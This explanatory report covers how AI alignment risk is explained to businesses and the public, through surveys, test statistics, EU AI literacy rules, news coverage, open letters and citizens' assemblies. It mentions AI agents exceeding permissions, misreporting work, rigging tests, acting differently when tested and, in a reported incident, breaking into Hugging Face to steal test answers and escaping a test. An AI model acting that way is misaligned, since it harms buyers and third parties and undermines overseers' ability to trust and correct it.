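More independent research covers AI in general rather than agents. *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,735 executives, conducted in autumn 2025 for North Carolina State University and an accountants' association. Of those surveyed, 46% considered AI a major or top-ten risk, while 30% said AI risks were a focus of their executives or board. Only about a quarter reported having enough skilled staff or adequate IT systems.

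The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that the share of large American companies disclosing AI as a risk to their investors rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. But fewer than 3% disclosed AI expertise among their directors, compared with 51% for technology skills. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the 83% doesn't show that their boards understand AI.

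Executives' concerns about AI overlap only partly with alignment. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) surveyed 2,360 business leaders and found that 53% listed privacy and cybersecurity among their top three concerns about AI, and 41% listed "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions". The second option combines a lack of understanding with a lack of control, so a banker who can't explain a loan decision to a regulator would choose it, and so would a manager whose AI agent ignored a spending limit.

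Surveys of what executives know about AI mostly record opinions. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), which didn't test respondents' knowledge, 75% of board members rated their understanding of AI as equal to or better than their peers', while more than a third of chief executives said their boards overestimated what AI could replace.

Evidence on how to explain alignment to businesses is even thinner. None of these surveys tested how well executives understood an explanation, and there seems to be no published experiment with boards like those with legislators. The advice to start with familiar business risks is therefore plausible but untested. A trade association could test it cheaply by giving half of a group of managers a page written in research terms and the other half a page in business terms, then asking them all to write questions for a supplier.

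### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a supplier tells the finance director that its agent processed 300 test invoices without a failure. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

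The upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in a meeting. If the company processes 20,000 invoices a month, that limit means up to about 200 failures a month, though the agent may do far better.

A company can use the same arithmetic to work out how much testing it needs. To support an upper limit of 20 failures a month, or 0.1%, the supplier would need about 3,000 clean runs. For two a month it would need about 30,000. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or roughly 315 invoices a month.

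All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of the company's 20,000 monthly invoices don't match an order, and the agent wrongly pays half of them. That would cause 200 failures a month. If the supplier tested only invoices that matched, the agent could pass 300 or even 30,000 tests without revealing the problem. Repetition also makes a test look larger than it is. Running 30 invoices ten times each may provide little more information than running them once, and if the agent passes 30 separate tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is still nearly 10%.

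The finance director can deal with much of this by choosing 300 of last year's invoices at random, including the messy ones, and repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model. She can't rule out that the agent recognises a test and behaves differently. A payment limit enforced by software outside the agent helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. With a limit of $500 per invoice, 200 wrong payments a month would cost at most $100,000.

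### Fitting findings into existing procedures

Many companies already have a procedure for recording results like this. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the invoicing agent, a company could name the person who can switch it off (govern), list the accounts it can reach (map), record the test result with its upper limit (measure) and decide what to do after a wrong payment (manage). The framework also covers systems from other companies and, according to Market Business News, contingency plans for higher-risk failures.

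NIST wrote the framework before companies used agents widely. The framework advises companies to measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. This is sound advice for a system that predicts late payments, but it may not be enough for a model that can recognise a test. Governments have started to fill such gaps. Singapore's governance framework for agents tells developers to limit the tools each agent can use, and NIST began an initiative on agent standards in 2026.

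ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, notes that the standard emphasises competence, documentation and continual improvement. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and suppliers can advertise the certificate. But the certificate applies to the supplier's management system, not the behaviour of a particular model. A buyer should ask which products the certificate covers and whether the supplier's risk assessment considers reward hacking or agents that exceed their permissions.

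Supplier contracts can be more specific. Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that companies are already passing AI training requirements on to their contractors. But contracts often define a security incident as unauthorised access, which may not cover a wrong payment that an agent makes with its own valid password. The finance director could ask for a clause that covers harmful actions by the agent, whether or not an attacker is involved. She also needs access to the agent's logs and notice before the supplier changes the model, because her test results apply only to the old one.

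Contracts also have to settle who pays if an AI agent causes harm. In the IBM survey that IT-Online reported, 20% of executives thought the supplier and the company using the system should share liability proportionally, 14% thought the supplier should be liable, and 19% wanted adequate regulation, which doesn't yet exist. A small company may be unable to negotiate any of these terms with a large developer, but it can still restrict what the agent can access.

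Insurance may leave a gap too. Cyber policies typically cover attacks, and crime policies cover theft or fraud. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier, the loss may fall under neither. In 2026, standard wording became available for American insurers that want to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The finance director should describe a specific failure to her broker and ask for a written answer on whether her policies cover it. Agents are also difficult to insure because insurers set prices from past claims and have few involving agents. A fault in one popular model could also lead many customers to claim at once.

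### AI literacy under Article 4

Companies in the European Union have a legal duty to teach their staff about AI. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. From February 2025 they had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf.

In 2026 the EU softened this duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The European Commission had proposed removing companies' direct obligation, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a duty to "support" AI literacy, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since 27 July 2026, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The amended text, reproduced in *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that they don't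 have to guarantee any individual's level. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding "obligation of means", meaning a company must make a suitable effort but doesn't have to prove a result.

The 2025 version of the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, leaves the details to companies. At a minimum, they should give staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether the company is a provider or a deployer and what risks its particular systems pose, and base the training on these points. Staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, should know that it can invent facts. Asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. Companies can keep their own record of training and don't need a certificate. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, quotes the same advice on certificates from the version updated on 27 July 2026.

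National authorities have been able to enforce the AI literacy duty since August 2026. The European Commission expects penalties to be more likely when poor training has led to an incident. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it causes harm.

Neither the article nor the guidance mentions misalignment, but the training has to reflect the risks of the systems in use. A company whose staff only use a chatbot could probably comply by teaching them that chatbots can invent facts. A company with an invoicing agent has a strong reason to teach its staff that the agent may exceed its permissions or report work it hasn't done.

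Interface proposes three levels of training. Everyone learns the basics, people who use AI in their jobs learn how their systems fail and when to report a problem, and people who oversee high-risk systems learn to detect malfunctions and intervene. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes recruitment and credit scoring. An invoicing agent would probably fall outside it, but the clerk who supervises the agent still needs to know how to stop it. A company could therefore give the most advanced training to anyone who supervises an agent that can spend money.

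Attendance records don't show whether training works. Interface advises against certifying AI literacy until someone has validated a way to measure it in the workplace, because existing tests were designed for students and the general public. In the meantime, a manager could show staff a log in which the agent reports a payment that is missing from the bank statement, and check whether they notice the mismatch.

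### "Aligned" and "safe" as selling points

"Aligned" has several meanings, and a supplier that uses it to describe an agent may mean only that the agent follows instructions. "Safe" is just as vague, and could refer to content filters, data security or the results of a test. A buyer can ask what the supplier tested, on which version of the model, and who checked the results. A specific result is more useful than the description "safe and aligned". For example, if the agent stayed within its payment limit in 2,990 of 3,000 tests, a finance director can use that figure to estimate losses.

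American law gives buyers some protection by requiring advertisers to have evidence for factual claims. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. A regulator would find it harder to prove that a product isn't "aligned", because the supplier could choose whichever meaning of the word suited it.

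Defenders of commercial AI development argue that customers' demand for reliable products pays for alignment work. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is a good example. To make its language models follow instructions better, OpenAI trained them on human feedback, a technique that alignment researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT. Buyers who ask about permissions and reward hacking give suppliers another reason to spend money on both.

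But customers mainly pay to fix failures they notice. They may like an assistant that flatters them, and code rigged to pass its tests looks finished. Companies may also hide failures from other buyers. UAI Notícias reports that more than a third of executives in the Workato survey said their organisation would try to resolve a serious agent incident quietly. Most buyers also don't wait until they are ready. IT-Online reports that when AI deployment gets ahead of governance, 56% of the executives IBM surveyed continue within agreed risk limits, and only a third delay until their governance catches up.

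Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The finance director's contract can give her supplier a reason to prevent wrong payments, but it gives the supplier much less reason to study whether a future model would hide its actions from the people overseeing it.

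## Reaching the public through media and public deliberation

An AI system can harm people who never bought it, and most of them learn about alignment from a news story, a video or a friend who saw one. A news story can reach millions of people in a day, but the researchers whose work it covers have little control over the wording. A writer controls every word of a book but reaches only those who choose to read it. A citizens' assembly gives its members several days with experts, but it includes only a few dozen people.

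### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported some harm and to sort the harms by type. About half of these articles covered societal risks such as job losses and deception, and a third covered legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7%, or about 1,180 articles, covered existential risks, the category that included misalignment. These made up less than 3% of all the articles collected.

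The 7% figure is rough because human coders disagreed with more than a third of GPT-4o's labels in a few categories, although many of those labels were defensible. The figure also depends on how broadly researchers define the category. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, sorted harms reported in six countries using a different list. One category on that list combined unreliable systems with dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and 20% of the American articles on harm fell into it.

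Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about systems that work badly, such as chatbots whose safeguards users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. So two people who follow "AI safety" in the news may have different problems in mind. But coverage doesn't simply determine opinion. Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%), yet by September 2026 YouGov was finding more worry about it among liberals.

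Researchers disagree about whether news coverage of AI is too enthusiastic or too gloomy. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story. Nielsen (2024), who then directed the institute, concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. By contrast, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 that found sensational headlines, many of them warnings.

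Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from three leading American newspapers and found mostly cautious coverage that focused on present uses and went to neither extreme. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT, which may explain some of the difference from the British headlines. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors, though an independent source might not have changed the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch may quote only the vendor and also have good news to report. Still, a reader can easily check whether an article quotes anyone who doesn't profit from the product.

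### What reporters have to work with

A reporter may have an afternoon to cover a system card of several hundred pages, and the company that published it holds most of the evidence. An editor often writes the headline. Freethink quotes the writer Matthew Hutson as saying that people engage more with threatening news, so a publisher that depends on clicks has a reason to choose the frightening version of a story.

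Fortune's coverage of an open letter in July 2026 shows two of these problems. According to the full headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the workers want Washington's help "building an AI slowdown plan", but Nolan explains in the article that they aren't asking any company to slow down now. She also reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, as OpenAI said at the time. A month later, METR cast doubt on that motive, using transcripts that no reporter had in July.

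Several organisations train journalists to cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms and teaches them about AI. The Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series offers shorter courses, with more emphasis on holding companies and governments to account for how they use AI. Tarbell, which also publishes the AI policy outlet Transformer, has received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded AI fellows in Congress. Newsrooms, like congressional offices, should disclose who pays their fellows.

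No one seems to have published a test of whether such training makes articles more accurate. A fellowship could run one by asking researchers to mark errors in articles by fellows and by reporters it narrowly rejected, without telling the researchers who wrote each article.

Researchers can also help reporters by stating a finding and its main condition in one sentence short enough to quote whole.

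### Two open letters

An open letter gives reporters a short text and a list of names. Two letters about AI risk have received wide attention, and their organisers made almost opposite choices about what to include.

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
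| Early signatories | More than 350 scientists, executives and public figures | More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies |
| Notable absences | Meta's leaders | Employees of xAI |
| Left out | How AI could cause extinction, how likely this is, and what anyone should do about it | The word "extinction", what would justify slowing down, and who would decide |

The 2023 statement is one sentence of 22 words. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on deep learning. LeCun did not sign, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

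The signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority alongside nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further in its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". A scientist who thinks extinction is very unlikely but worth preventing could sign the statement and reject the headline. The comparison with nuclear war also put off some of Rethink Priorities' respondents.

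A week later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter listed signs that policymakers were paying attention. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had replied that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and the White House's new research plan mentioned existential risk. But the White House had published its plan a week before the statement, so the statement can't have prompted that mention. Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the statement. He had met the heads of the three companies the week before the statement, so it may have encouraged him to do something he was already considering.

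The 2026 letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The employees warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Experts told Nolan that the companies therefore want neutral rules and a way to verify that everyone follows them.

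The letter's supporters and critics agree that its wording is mild. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this a strength. He thinks the letter is deliberately ambiguous about the danger, and that people could sign it without believing in any particular catastrophe or wanting a slowdown today. The post also quotes Nate Soares, who accuses the signatories of "softpedaling". Soares objects to their opening, which says AI could make the future dramatically better but this isn't guaranteed. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, nobody would introduce the problem by praising the commute. He also thinks readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, when some signatories mean the end of humanity.

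Soares is right that a reader could finish the letter without learning that some signatories fear extinction. But fewer people would have signed his version, and the 1,200 insiders who signed the letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, show the public that worry about speed extends well beyond a few campaigners.

The list of signatories doesn't show what most employees think. A copy from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 47% of them from Anthropic. Almost a quarter of all signatories are anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. According to an estimate that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

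OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called for coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees' phrase had reached legislators in under six weeks. But these lawmakers also described the recent behaviour of AI models as a warning shot, and they might have written a similar letter without the employees' example. Later that month, ten members of the House of Representatives wrote to their leaders. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) describes their concern about incidents and risky testing, and doesn't mention the employees' letter.

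Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was one of more than a thousand signatories, and few people outside the industry noticed his signature. His resignation in September got senators' attention. It may have carried more weight because resigning meant giving something up.

### Whom the warnings serve

Some critics think that publicity about extinction helps the companies that issue the warnings. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in a 2023 essay for Undark that discussing a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. The warnings also work as advertising, since a technology that could end humanity sounds like one that no business or country should ignore. Calo believed that most of the signatories were sincere, so proof of their sincerity doesn't answer his argument, which is about the effect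 of their warning.

The Center for AI Safety replied to such critics that AI poses many urgent risks and that some remedies address several at once. For example, if the law made developers liable for harm, they would have to pay for copyright infringement as well as for helping someone make a chemical weapon. Calo responded that money and attention are finite in practice, whatever is possible in theory.

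The evidence on attention is mostly against Calo. Existential risk took up a small share of the coverage of AI's harms, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about it didn't consistently reduce readers' concern about present harms. Neither result covers funding or committees' time. Calo also saw no obvious path from the AI of 2023 to a system that could get around every attempt to contain it. OpenAI's agents have since got out of one controlled test, although people eventually stopped them.

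His argument about what companies do after they sign is stronger. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement, and a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is a respectable position, but it delayed any rules.

The 2026 letter is harder to dismiss as marketing, because a slowdown would cost the signatories' employers money. However, a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the leading companies from those that are catching up. The public can look at whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, such as a requirement to publish its own incidents, since guessing at motives won't settle the question.

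### A bestseller and a YouTube channel

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's, and they want governments to ban its development. They think that nobody is close to solving alignment. Because the title leaves out "with methods like today's", someone who sees only the cover may conclude that they think alignment is impossible.

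The book reached the New York Times bestseller list. The list reflects weekly sales, and the authors' supporters had campaigned for advance orders, so a place on it is weak evidence of how many people finished the book. Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari in the Guardian found the argument clear, if hard to accept. Stephen Marche in the New York Times disliked the book intensely, and Jacob Aron in New Scientist rejected its conclusion. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who take AI risk seriously. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, objected that the argument relies on a sudden leap in AI's capabilities that the authors barely defend.

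Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a talk about the book, but there seems to be no similar survey of its readers. A publisher or library could run one by asking people about AI before and after they read the book.

Online video reaches people who would never buy such a book. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released a dramatised account of the *AI 2027* scenario in July 2025, and it has had several million views. The video lasts about half an hour, but YouTube counts a view long before the end. In a 2025 comparison of channels about AI safety, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen instead estimated the minutes people watched and weighted them by their own ratings of the audience and the message. This is a better measure of attention, but it depends on their judgement and can't be used to tell whether viewers understood the videos.

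A video is also hard to update as its subject changes. In 2025, critics of *AI 2027*, including the pseudonymous physicist titotal, challenged the model behind its dates. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more than once since, but somebody who finds the video today gets the original story. The channel could at least pin a dated note under it with the current forecast.

### Several days with experts

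Members of a citizens' assembly or citizens' jury can question the people trying to convince them, which readers and viewers can't do. Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen people and, from those who volunteer, select a group that matches the population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. The members read a briefing, question experts who disagree with one another, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and agree or vote on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a version that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, participants answer the same questions privately before and after the process, so researchers can measure how their answers changed. They don't need to reach agreement.

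In 2019, researchers in Manchester worked with Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to hold two juries of 18 people, each lasting five days. The jurors weighed an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. When the system diagnosed strokes or matched donated kidneys to patients, they favoured accuracy. When it screened job applicants or helped decide what happened to offenders, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. The regulator used the findings in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, which tells organisations to consider the setting when they decide what to explain. Although the juries were too small to estimate national opinion, they showed the regulator that a single rule would not suit every use.

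A Norwegian deliberative poll measured changes in opinion more rigorously, because it had a control group. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, reported the results in 2024. Participants discussed whether the state should use AI to decide where refugees settle, who gets help to find work, and who gets parole. They learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them overall. An assembly on alignment, then, may not make people more worried, and a campaign would better suit organisers who would accept only that outcome.

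Taiwan's government acted fastest. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They met online in small groups and strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included such a requirement. The ministry had chosen the topic because it already wanted to act, so the participants may have strengthened an existing plan more than they created a new one.

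None of these groups discussed whether people might lose control of AI, so we don't know how a group of ordinary people would judge that risk after hearing evidence for several days.

The answer would depend partly on who wrote the briefing. Usually the organisers draft it, the funder chooses the question, and a panel of outside experts checks the text for bias. In 2023, for example, Meta worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. These questions are about alignment in the broad sense of which values a system should follow. But a briefing on them gives participants no reason to ask how a developer would notice if its chatbot hid its behaviour, or whether the company should build a more powerful one.

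Suppose the legislator wants an assembly to consider her testing bill. "AI agents have escaped a test and attacked another company" and "developers test their models extensively before release" are both accurate, and a briefing with only one of them would bias the discussion. She could send the draft to someone who shares Soares's views and someone who shares Calo's, and keep only the text that both accept as fair. Where they disagree, she can print both versions side by side. She should also say in advance what she will do with the assembly's recommendations. If she promises only to "take note" of them, people may reasonably wonder whether taking part is worth several weekends of their time.

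### The public or the people in charge

Some people who worry about alignment would prefer to talk only to officials and experts, not the wider public. A few hundred people make most of the decisions, and an official can spend an hour on an argument that a voter would hear only as a slogan. Governments also prepare for asteroid impacts and biological weapons without much public demand. A mass campaign could tie alignment to one party, and the other party might then oppose it for that reason alone.

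The other fear is simplification, which some campaigners openly accept. They want to frighten people first and add the qualifications once they have the public's attention. This works only if the same people are still listening later. It also makes it easy for opponents to answer a campaign's slogans by quoting its own qualifications.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that AI safety has enough policy ideas but too few people pressing governments to adopt them. The post focuses mostly on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers rather than on public campaigning. He estimates that most of these policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He treats public pressure, which makes inaction politically damaging, as a separate route and doesn't say which route matters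 more.

His evidence is uneven. In 2023, 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI were with industry, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. This supports his claim that officials hear mainly from companies. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation and found "takeover" in only one, but a submission could discuss "loss of human control" at length without using the word "takeover". He acknowledges that he runs an organisation that does the work he wants funders to support.

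If people could lose their jobs or their lives because of AI, they have a claim to help decide how much risk to take, even if they decide badly. This argument from rights doesn't depend on which route works better. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, signed the 2026 letter partly because he thinks democratic processes should determine the pace of progress. He adds that this is impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to decide.

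Staying silent also no longer seems like a way to avoid polarisation, because liberals and conservatives already differ in how much they worry about AI, and their news outlets describe different dangers. So far the split hasn't stopped politicians from working together. Three of the ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September were Republicans. A public campaign could still widen the split, especially if its best-known speakers all came from one side.

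Inconsistent messages also create a practical problem for organisations that speak to both audiences. The head of CeSIA describes about ten groups that wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but they named no specific risk in the submission because they feared officials would dismiss it. CeSIA declined to sign. An official who read the submission after hearing one of these groups warn privately about losing control of AI could reasonably have asked which version the group believed.
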